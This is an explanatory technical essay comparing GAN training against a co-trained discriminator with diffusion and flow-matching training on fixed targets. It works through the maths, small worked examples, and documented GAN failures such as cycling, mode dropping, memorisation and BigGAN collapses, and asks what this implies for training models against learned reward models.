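# What the move from GANs to diffusion models shows about training against a learned judge

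## Training image generators with and without a learned judge

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Researchers introduced GANs in 2014, and they produced the most convincing synthetic photographs until about 2020. By 2022 two other families had replaced them: diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and autoregressive models, which learn to predict a picture piece by piece. Neither needs a second network to judge its outputs. As late as 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) stated that GANs "currently hold the state-of-the-art on most image generation tasks", then reported diffusion models that did better. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current image model that learns by denoising and then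 goes through reinforcement learning against reward models, which are networks that score images for qualities such as appearance and how well they match the prompt. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a ByteDance video model with the same diffusion-transformer design. ByteDance launched a later model in that line, Seedance 2.5, in July 2026 (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026).

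The move from GANs to diffusion models matters beyond image generation because the second network in a GAN is one example of a common arrangement, in which a trained model scores outputs and another model is trained to get higher scores. Developers use reward models this way to fit language models to human preferences. The history of GANs could be a warning about that practice if people gave up on training against a judge that is also learning because it didn't work, or a reassurance if they found out how to make it work. It could also be neither, if they left for unrelated reasons. Which reading is right depends on what the newer methods do in place of the judge.

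### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the competition as follows. A network G, the generator, takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z). Another network D, the discriminator, takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks work on the same quantity:

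V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

The first average is high when real images score near 1, and the second is high when generated images score near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. Since one network gains what the other loses, the solution is an equilibrium between them rather than a minimum of V. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines a local equilibrium as a point where neither network can reduce its own loss by making a small change to its weights while the other's weights stay fixed.

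The two updates alternate. To update the discriminator, the program generates a batch of images, draws a batch of real ones, and adjusts D's weights slightly in the direction that raises V. It may do this k times in a row; Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. To update the generator, the program generates images from fresh random inputs and runs them through the discriminator. It then uses the chain rule to find which small changes to G's weights would lower V, and makes them. This step uses no real images, so the generator gets information about the data only through the slope of the discriminator's score.

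Goodfellow and colleagues decided against training D to completion before every generator step because it would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, risk overfitting. They relied on alternating between the two networks to keep D near its best, "so long as G changes slowly enough". They also had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). This objective has the same point of balance but gives far stronger gradients early in training, when the generated images are so poor that D scores them near 0, where log(1 − D) is almost flat. At a score of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) in the discriminator's raw output (the number that D then squeezes into the range from 0 to 1) is only 0.01 in size, while the slope of log D is 0.99.

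What would this game reach if it went perfectly? Write p(x) for the probability of image x in the real data and q(x) for its probability under the generator. At each x the discriminator contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and a little calculus puts the maximum at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues substitute D* back into V and get −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. With a perfect discriminator, the generator is therefore trained to minimize the divergence between its distribution and the data's. The game has one solution, q = p, where D* is 1/2 everywhere.

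The 2014 convergence proof assumes that D reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates act directly on q. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that in practice both players are neural networks, the updates act on their weights, and results that depend on convexity "do not apply". The 2014 theory identifies the solution but does not show that training neural networks will reach it, and GANs became notorious for failing to converge.

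### Maximum likelihood

Autoregressive models rest on an older idea. Cut an image into a sequence of elements x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, which may be pixels or codes for small patches. The probability of the whole image is then a product: the probability of the first element, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The network takes the real elements up to some position and outputs a probability for every possible next element. Its loss is

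L = − sum over i of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

averaged over the training images. Making L small means giving the training data high probability, hence the name maximum likelihood. If the model gives the true next element a probability of 1/4, that element costs two bits; at 1/2 it costs one. Language models get their basic training from the same loss, with words or word fragments as the elements.

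This loss differs from GAN training in two ways. It doesn't depend on the model's own outputs, because the model predicts each element from real preceding elements and is scored against the real next one. It also adds an almost unlimited penalty when the model gives almost no probability to a kind of image in the training data, whereas a GAN generator that never produces that kind of image is penalized only if the discriminator's score happens to reflect the gap. The drawback is that during sampling the model has to build an image one element at a time from its own earlier choices, which it never did in training.

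### Denoising and flow matching

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion its standard form. It starts from a process with nothing to learn in it, which destroys an image by adding Gaussian noise in small steps. They used 1,000 steps, with a noise variance that rose from 0.0001 at the first to 0.02 at the last, by which point hardly a trace of the image remains. The sum of many Gaussian steps is again Gaussian, so the program can jump straight to any step t:

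xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. One training step goes like this. Draw a real image, a random t and some noise; mix them by the formula; give the mixture and t to the network; compare its prediction of the noise with the noise that actually went in. The loss is the squared error,

L = average of ‖ε − εθ(xₜ, t)‖²

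with εθ for the network's prediction. There is one network and one quantity to reduce.

To generate, the program begins with pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step zero. It makes no difference in principle whether the network predicts the noise or the clean image, because each determines the other once xₜ is known. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) goes through the algebra: at a given step the squared error in the clean image is the squared error in the noise times (1 − aₜ)/aₜ, so the same predictor minimises both. (In practice it did matter a little. Ho and colleagues got worse pictures in early trials when they predicted the image directly.)

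Diffusion models count as likelihood-based because the chain of denoising steps assigns a probability to every image, and a weighted sum of the squared errors is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights. The unweighted loss puts less emphasis on removing very faint noise and more on the harder cases. It gave slightly worse likelihoods but much better pictures. The loss that made diffusion competitive with GANs is therefore a small, deliberate departure from maximum likelihood.

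Most recent systems use a close relative. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) allows many kinds of path between noise and data, and practice has largely settled on the straight one, under the name of rectified flow. With a clean image x₀ and pure noise x₁,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, for t between 0 and 1

The velocity along this line is v = x₁ − x₀, and the network learns to predict it from xₜ and t, again under a squared error. Generation starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocities back to t = 0. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), nearly straight paths can reduce the number of steps a sampler needs. The survey credits the image model Stable Diffusion 3 with making rectified flow prominent and lists HunyuanVideo, Step-Video-T2V, Goku and Wan among the video models that scaled it up. *Restoring Semantic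 Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) says that current advanced models generally use rectified flow. The velocity error is also still related to likelihood, and *GenRM-Flow* (2026) treats it, up to a weighting over t, as a stand-in for negative log-likelihood.

In flow matching, many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same point xₜ, each with its own velocity. A network that receives only xₜ and t cannot match them all, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) writes the target as this conditional expectation and restates the result that training on the individual velocities is equivalent to training on the average. This makes the method practical because the average is unknown but the individual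 velocities can be computed.

### Measuring quality and speed

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* also introduced the measure by which the field kept score, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. To compute it, one passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, a network that had already learned to classify photographs, and records its internal features for each image. One then summarises each set by the mean m and the covariance C of its features, as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution, and calculates

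FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Poor images and a lack of variety both raise the FID, which is why Dhariwal and Nichol chose it as their default metric, though they granted that such metrics "are not a perfect proxy" for human judgement.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17, against 3.26 for the strongest comparable GAN in their table. When they kept the weights of the original likelihood bound, their model's FID was much worse, at 13.51. The figures also show that likelihood and picture quality are only loosely related. Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, needed 3.03 bits per colour value to encode the test images, clearly better than the diffusion model's figure of at most 3.75, but its FID was 65.93. Ho and colleagues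 found that their own model used most of its bits on details too fine to see, which partly explains how a model can encode images well and still generate poor ones.

FID doesn't measure speed, where GANs had a clear advantage. A GAN turns random numbers into an image with a single pass through the generator, which is called one-step generation. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 passes. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 for most of their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also showed that 25 passes, still far more than a GAN's one, were enough to outperform BigGAN-deep, the GAN they used for comparison. At a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, their best model had an FID of 4.59 with 250 passes and 5.44 with 25, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep.

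### A moving target and a fixed one

The difference between the two kinds of training is easy to see in an example small enough to calculate by hand. Each "image" is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The generator has one parameter, the probability r that it produces +1, and the correct value of r is 0.5.

Suppose that r, the generator's probability of producing +1, is 0.8. The formula for the best discriminator gives D* = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385 at +1 and D* = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714 at −1. The generator makes too many +1s, and these scores correctly push it towards −1. If it overshoots to r = 0.2, the correct scores swap, and a discriminator that still gives the old ones pushes the generator further in the wrong direction.

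A denoiser for the same data behaves differently. Take a clean value x, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and call the result y. The best guess at x under a squared error is the average of the clean values that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each is. By Bayes' rule, +1 is e^(2y/s²) times as likely as −1, and the weighted average of the two comes to

best denoiser(y) = tanh(y/s²)

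With s = 1 and y = 0.5, the clean value was +1 with probability 0.731 and −1 with probability 0.269, so its average is 0.462. This calculation uses only the data and the noise, not the generator.

| Generator's probability of +1 | Best discriminator's score at +1 | Best discriminator's score at −1 | Best denoiser at y = 0.5, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
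| 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.385 | 0.462 |

In a diffusion model the denoiser is itself the generator, but its training target doesn't depend on how good the network is. At y = 0.5, the target is 0.462 when the network outputs 0 for every input, and it is still 0.462 after a million updates. The same is true of flow matching, where the target is a velocity. Halfway along the path, at t = 0.5 and xₜ = 0.25, the best velocity is (0.25 − 0.462)/0.5, or −0.424, whatever the network currently predicts. In maximum likelihood, the loss function stays −½ log r − ½ log(1 − r) as training changes r. It equals 0.916 at both r = 0.8 and r = 0.2, and its minimum is 0.693 at r = 0.5. Dhariwal and Nichol list this property, "a stationary training objective", among the attractions of diffusion models.

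Stopping the discriminator's updates would give a GAN a stationary objective, but the generator needs those updates to settle on the right answer. In the example, if the scores stay fixed at 0.385 and 0.714 while the generator improves, its average score rises from 0.451 at r = 0.8 to 0.549 at r = 0.5, the right answer, and keeps rising to 0.714 at r = 0, where the generator produces only −1. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) contains the general rule for data on a discrete set: against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output where the score is highest, whether or not that matches the correct distribution. At the equilibrium itself, the discriminator is constant, so every value of r earns the same score, and the generator stays at 0.5 only because of how the discriminator would respond if it left.

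The moving target may be only part of the trouble with GANs. A variational autoencoder, which compresses images with one network and restores them with another, also has moving targets, because both networks learn together and each changes the problem the other faces. But those two networks reduce one shared loss, while a GAN's discriminator and generator push a shared quantity in opposite directions. This opposition, combined with the moving target, sets adversarial training apart.

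A fixed target does not guarantee good pictures either. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, point out that a network of unlimited capacity would meet the flow-matching target for its training set exactly, and so reproduce only the training images. Real networks produce new images because they fit the target imperfectly, and the errors they make depend on how the loss measures error. Plain squared error treats all directions in pixel space alike. Weighting the directions differently would keep the same ideal target but change what an imperfect network learns. Lin and colleagues blame squared error for samples that look unlike the data, and their remedy is to bring back a discriminator. Whether or not their whole diagnosis is right, fixing the target does not determine how an imperfect network will err.

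### Which methods have a co-trained judge

A learned judge is any trained model whose score of an output is used to train or steer the generator. It is a *co-trained judge* if the generator's training signal passes through it and it keeps learning from the generator's current outputs. A *frozen judge* is trained first and then stays fixed while the generator improves against it. The main methods are classified this way below.

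| Method | Does the generator's signal pass through a learned judge? | Does that judge keep learning from the generator's outputs? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes, the discriminator | Yes, in alternation with the generator | Co-trained |
| Autoregressive model, maximum likelihood | No | No judge to update | None |
| Diffusion or flow matching | No | No judge to update | None |
| Diffusion with classifier guidance | Only during sampling | No | Frozen |
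| Training on a pretrained network's measure of visual similarity | Yes | No | Frozen |
| Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model | Yes | No | Frozen |
| Continuous adversarial flow models | Yes, a discriminator | Yes | Co-trained |

Classifier guidance helped diffusion models overtake GANs on ImageNet. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy versions of real, labelled images, then kept it fixed while the diffusion model generated. They shifted each denoising step slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for the desired class. At 256 by 256 pixels, this lowered the FID from 10.94 to 4.59. BigGAN-deep scored 6.95, so the diffusion model needed guidance to beat the GAN on that test. On photographs of bedrooms, their diffusion model beat StyleGAN, a leading GAN, without guidance, scoring 1.90 to StyleGAN's 2.35. The diffusion training loss doesn't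 include a learned judge, but some of the record-setting systems used one during generation.

Lin and colleagues discuss losses that use a frozen, pretrained network to judge visual similarity. They write that the generator can exploit such a network, causing artefacts in the images. Training the judge along with the generator counters this but brings back the dynamics of a GAN. A designer who wants a learned judge seems to face one problem or the other.

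Some real systems are hard to classify. The last training stage of Qwen-Image-2.0 uses separate reward models for aesthetics, agreement between text and image, portrait quality, instruction following and visual consistency. In a loop around the whole training process, its developers collect the model's failures and sort them by cause. For failures they trace to too little reinforcement learning, they use "automated reward policy adjustment" before the next round. If that adjustment changes the reward models, the judge does learn from the generator's outputs, but between rounds rather than at every step. The second condition is therefore a matter of degree, and how often the judge is updated may be as important as whether it is updated at all.

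A learned component can also affect the generator without judging it. Like many current systems, Qwen-Image-2.0 denoises compressed codes rather than pixels. A separately trained autoencoder produces these codes and therefore determines the space in which the squared error is measured. It doesn't score the generator's outputs, so it isn't a judge under the definition, although its own training may have involved one.

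### Tamed or escaped

There are two main readings of the move from GANs to diffusion models. Either people *tamed* training against a co-trained judge by making it reliable, or they *escaped* it by reaching the same goal with a method that has no such judge. The distinction matters in practice because an escape needs something to replace the judge. Diffusion uses real images and noise of known strength, which can be combined to produce as many correct answers as training requires. Someone who wants a model to give honest advice has no comparable supply of correct answers, and could adopt a method for taming the judge far more easily than one for escaping it.

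Evidence that training against a learned judge has been tamed would have to come from systems in which a co-trained judge provides most of the training signal. The recipe would need to train dependably from different random starts and carry over to new datasets and larger networks without another round of trial and error. A good FID from one carefully tuned run would show little, since GANs had plenty of those before 2020. The case would be stronger with an explanation of why the recipe works, confirmed by removing the supposed cause and seeing the failures return. Hybrids provide partial evidence. Lin and colleagues took a finished flow-matching model, trained it against a discriminator for 10 more passes through the data, and saw its FID without guidance drop from 8.26 to 3.63; ten more passes of ordinary flow matching left it at 8.64. This is good evidence that a co-trained judge can add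 something, but much weaker evidence that it could have trained the generator alone, because the generator had already been trained toward a fixed target. Their method can also train a generator from scratch, though less efficiently, and such runs bear more directly on the question.

The move from GANs to diffusion counts as an escape from the learned judge only if the successful systems have no co-trained judge in their main loss, their components or their later training stages. Diffusion must also meet the same goal as GANs, which offered good pictures in a single step. If it matches their picture quality but needs a discriminator again to generate in one step, it has escaped the judge for quality but not for speed. Finally, adversarial training must still have been unreliable when the field moved on. Later success at stabilising it would not undo the escape, because the method could have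 been unreliable at the time and become reliable afterwards.

Neither would be right if the judge had little to do with the outcome. That would be the case if GANs trained well enough at scale and lost anyway, or if the newer models won because of better architectures and more computing power. Comparisons from the time are hard to interpret for this reason. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that part of the GANs' remaining lead came from years of refinement to GAN architectures, and much of their own gain came from refining the architecture of diffusion models too. To settle the matter, a comparison would have to hold the architecture, data and computing budget equal and change only the source of the training signal.

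## What goes wrong when generator and judge train together

People who trained GANs used "instability" for several different faults. The two networks might circle the right answer or drift away from it. The discriminator might become so accurate that the generator got no useful gradient, or it might memorise its training images. The generator might make sharp images of only some of the things in the data. One fault can set off another, but each has its own cause, so fixing one may not fix the others.

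| Failure | Mechanism | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling or divergence | Each network's update undoes the other's progress | Training does not reach the equilibrium |
| No equilibrium | The generator can always gain against the current discriminator | The game has no equilibrium to reach |
| Vanishing gradients | A near-perfect discriminator is flat around generated images | The judge: its scores are right but give no direction |
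| Mode dropping | Each image gets its score separately, so duplicates cost little | Mostly the judge: training can settle in the wrong place |
| Memorisation | The discriminator recognises its training images, not real images in general | The judge: its scores are wrong for new real images |

Most of the evidence comes from networks built between 2017 and 2020, so it doesn't show how a GAN built today would behave.

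### Circling the answer

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two numbers. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its output at a single point a. The discriminator scores a point x as D(x) = bx, so b is the slope of its score. With a linear loss, the discriminator tries to raise D(0) − D(a), which is −ab, and the generator tries to raise D(a), which is ab. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0. If both networks update at the same time with step size h, the rules are

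a ← a + h·b

b ← b − h·a

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium, √(a² + b²), by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, that is a factor of about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step slows the drift but can't stop it, and with infinitely small steps the pair circles the equilibrium forever. With alternating updates, which real GANs usually use, Mescheder and colleagues observed a stable cycle with no sign of convergence.

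The R1 penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss equal to γ/2 times the average squared slope of its score at the real data, which here is (γ/2)b². The discriminator's update rule becomes b ← b − h·a − hγ·b. The table shows training with and without the penalty, starting from a = 1, b = 0, with h = 0.1 and γ = 1.

| Steps | a, no penalty | b, no penalty | Distance | a, with R1 | b, with R1 | Distance |
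|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 | 0.32 | −0.54 | 0.63 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | 1.64 | −0.01 | −0.00 | 0.008 |

Without the penalty, the generator reaches the right answer, a = 0, at about step 16. The discriminator's slope b is steepest at that point, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator starts to reverse its slope only after that. When a = 0, every value of b gives the discriminator the same objective value, so nothing in the game flattens the score. The penalty does flatten it, and after 100 steps the generator's distance from the right answer is under 1% of its starting value.

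Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to neural networks, both for R1 and for R2, which applies the same penalty at generated data. Their theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. It also assumes small learning rates and a start close to the equilibrium. The last condition is the hard one to meet, because real training starts far from equilibrium. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, where training with R1 alone diverged early on StackedMNIST, a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. They suggest that when generated images are still far from real ones, penalizing the discriminator's slope at real images does little to control its slope at generated ones.

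### Games with no equilibrium

The two-number game at least has a Nash equilibrium, a point from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) asked whether every GAN has one. An equilibrium exists whenever the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but designers often restrict the generator to keep training under control, and a restricted generator may be unable to match the data.

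Their theorem covers a case simple enough to solve, in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation above 1 in every direction. The generator applies a linear map to standard Gaussian noise. The map can't stretch the noise, so the outputs' standard deviation never exceeds 1. The discriminator can be any function. The original GAN then has no Nash equilibrium, and neither do several variants, some of them under further conditions.

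A calculation in one dimension shows why. Suppose the data are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator's best possible output is also centred on 0 but has a standard deviation of 1. Against that generator, the best discriminator's score is 0.33 at 0, where generated points are too common, and 0.69 at 2, where they are too rare. The generator can therefore raise its score by shifting all its output to one side. The discriminator then adjusts, and the generator shifts back. Training thus keeps moving the generator even after it has reached its best output.

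Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the setup. Farnia and Ozdaglar also show that two versions of the game do have an equilibrium in the reverse case, where the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, had already proved that approximate equilibria, where neither side can gain more than a small amount ε, exist under certain conditions. If single generators can produce any one point, then a mixture of enough of them, together with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, is such an equilibrium. The number of generators needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in the discriminator.

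Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator updates per run. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six runs, the objective improved quickly while the images got much worse. The GANs therefore had not stopped at a Nash equilibrium, but the test can't show whether no equilibrium existed or training had not reached one.

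The pictures had been good before the freeze, which suggests that a GAN can produce good pictures without being at a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can adjust within a limited neighbourhood after the generator moves. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that this is a Nash equilibrium if the discriminator has no room to adjust, and that with unlimited room it is the equilibrium of a game in which the generator moves first and the discriminator gives its best reply.

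### A judge that is too accurate

A discriminator that responds perfectly can also leave the generator with almost no gradient to learn from. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples they considered remarkably good. As the discriminator trained, the generator's gradient under the original loss, log(1 − D), shrank by several orders of magnitude.

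Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometrical. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 colour values, can reach only a thin sheet in the space of all such images. Real photographs probably occupy a thin sheet too. Two such sheets may cross, as two lines on a page do, but will almost never coincide over any stretch. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists. It scores real images 1 and generated images 0, and its score stays constant around almost every image of either kind. Their theorem assumes that the sheets don't line up and that neither distribution concentrates its probability where they cross. The result also covers the simpler case of two sets that don't touch.

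If the trained discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both score and slope, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. As ε goes to zero, so does the gradient. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the generator is supposed to be reducing, stays at its maximum of log 2 however close together the sheets lie. Besides cost and overfitting, then, there is another reason not to train the discriminator to completion: the generator would have nothing to learn from.

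The alternative loss, in which the generator maximises log D, avoids vanishing gradients but can make the updates unstable. Its gradient is the slope of the discriminator's score divided by the score itself. Both would be zero on generated images if the discriminator were perfect, so when it is nearly perfect, the generator follows the ratio of two small errors. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the updates have infinite variance if these errors are independent Gaussian noise, though they concede that independence is too strong an assumption. In their experiments with this loss, the gradients still got larger and noisier as the new discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the pictures visibly worse.

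The discriminator here classifies every image correctly, but it fails to train the generator because its scores don't indicate which small change would make a generated image more realistic.

### Mode dropping

The log D loss may also make it cheap to leave things out. When the real distribution p and the generated distribution q overlap and the discriminator is the best possible, Arjovsky and Bottou show that the generator is descending

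KL(q‖p) − 2 · JS(q, p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and JS the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first term averages log(q/p) over generated images, so it charges heavily for images that don't occur in the data and lightly for missing ones. Suppose the data are +1 and −1 in equal parts and the generator makes only +1. The first term is log 2, or 0.69, and subtracting the second brings the total down to 0.26. Under maximum likelihood the same omission would cost an infinite amount. (This argument needs overlapping distributions, so it doesn't apply to the two thin sheets.)

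A second explanation applies to many GAN losses. In the ±1 example, the generator could move probability directly from one value to the other, but an image generator has to change its images gradually, through whatever lies between one kind and the next. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) describes a case with two real points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated ones. The generated points start far from the data, and the discriminator separates them from both real points with a single boundary. The generator moves them just across it, the discriminator shifts the boundary, and the generator moves them across again. Because the discriminator only has to separate real points from generated ones, nothing sends one generated point to x₁ and the other to x₂, and both can get stuck near x₁.

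Sun and colleagues then compute the loss for each arrangement against the best possible discriminator. This loss is half of V, the quantity the generator tries to lower.

| Position of the two generated points | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.347 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 |

The best arrangement has one generated point on x₁ and one on x₂. If both are on x₁, moving one toward x₂ raises the loss from −0.477 to −0.347 before it gets there, so the generator is in a local minimum. The discriminator's scores, 1/3 at x₁ and 1 at x₂, show that there are too few generated points at x₂, but a generator that takes small steps from x₁ doesn't receive that information.

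With n distinct real points and n generated points, there are nⁿ − n! of these bad minima: 21 for three points and nearly ten billion for ten. The theorem assumes that the generated points can move freely and that the discriminator is always the best possible continuous function. Because such a function can change arbitrarily sharply, the loss jumps between a few fixed values. A real network would smooth the jumps and could in principle remove some of the minima. But on synthetic data, Sun and colleagues saw training enter the predicted minima.

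Results on StackedMNIST are a clearer sign that mode dropping is separate from non-convergence. When Huang and colleagues used both R1 and R2 with the ordinary GAN loss, training became stable, but the generator still produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image. It produced all 1,000 after they changed the loss to compare each generated image with a real one.

### How much variety can a discriminator enforce?

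Even if training ends with a discriminator that can't tell the two sources apart, the generator may not have learned the data. The 2014 theory implies that it has, but that theory allows the discriminator to be any function. Arora and colleagues studied discriminators with a fixed number of parameters, p, and a generator that only repeats a finite random sample from the real distribution. If the sample has somewhat more than p/ε² images, then with high probability no discriminator of that size can improve its objective by more than ε over guessing. Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity. The result assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the score, that small changes in the score cause only limited changes in the loss, and that the loss is bounded.

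The theorem means that beating the discriminator does not, in general, show that a generator is diverse. It is weaker as an explanation of the mode dropping that people observed. If the discriminator has p = 10 million parameters and ε = 0.1, the generator in the theorem has about p/ε², or a billion, different images, leaving out constants and logarithms. That many would satisfy most users. The theorem also shows that a repetitive generator could pass, but not that training would find one.

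In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang looked for repetition in real GANs with a test based on the birthday paradox. If a generator draws evenly from N different images, a sample of about √N has an even chance of containing a duplicate. For two GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, about 400 samples were enough, according to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018). That suggests a range of around 400², or 160,000, different faces. The estimate is rough, because a generator that makes a few faces far too often will also produce early duplicates. Arora and Zhang concluded that well-known GANs were probably not learning the full distribution, though both GANs in the CelebA test are long obsolete.

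### Memorising the training data

The discriminator sees the same real images repeatedly, so it can learn to tell them from generated ones by memorizing them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of different sizes from a set of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began the same way, but at some point the FID stopped falling and started to rise, and this happened sooner with smaller subsets. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first but drifted apart as quality declined.

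Images held out of training revealed the cause. As a run got worse, the discriminator gave these new real faces scores more and more like those of generated ones. Karras and colleagues turned this into a measure:

overfitting = (score on training images − score on held-out images) / (score on training images − score on generated images)

with each score averaged over a few hundred images. It is 0 when new real images score like the training images and 1 when they score like fakes. The generator suffers because its gradients become crude. They come to depend on a handful of features, and the generator is free to produce nonsense in everything else. One remedy, which the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes, is to show the discriminator only randomly altered images and to alter more of them as overfitting increases.

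A discriminator can memorise its training data without ruining the GAN. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, which introduced BigGAN, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) tested discriminators trained on ImageNet. These recognised over 98% of the training images as real, but their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images was only 50 to 55%, no better than guessing. The generators trained against them still set records. Brock and colleagues saw no problem with this because they think the discriminator's role is to distil the training data into a useful signal, which doesn't require it to generalise. Memorisation probably becomes harmful much sooner when the dataset is small.

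### BigGAN's collapses

BigGAN is the best-documented case of a large GAN breaking down. Brock and colleagues enlarged an existing design step by step, training on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Quality improved with nearly every step, but the larger runs began to collapse.

| Configuration | Updates before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 images | None in 1,000,000 | 15.30 |
| Batches of 1,024 | None in 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
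| Batches of 2,048 | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| The same, with layers 50% wider | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| The same, with three further changes to the design and training | 165,000 | 8.51 |

The last two rows are averages over eight random starts. Some of the changes also made the network learn faster, so 165,000 updates in the last row represent more progress than the same number in the third. Even so, settings that were safe at a small scale became unsafe at a large one. A collapse took only a few hundred updates, as the samples went from their best quality to their worst.

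Brock and colleagues monitored the weights, gradients and losses during training for a warning sign of collapse. The most informative statistics were the top three singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In a few of the generator's layers, typically the first, the largest value grew steadily and then exploded at the collapse. Capping these values prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so the growth seems to be a symptom. The discriminator's singular values were noisy, with sudden spikes, and its loss fell towards zero before jumping at the collapse.

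Memorisation was the suspected cause of the spikes. Once a discriminator confidently classifies every training image correctly, real images contribute almost no gradient, and generated images pull its scores down until it suddenly gets many real images wrong. But the fixes this idea suggested, such as a smaller discriminator, didn't help, and the explanation remained a conjecture.

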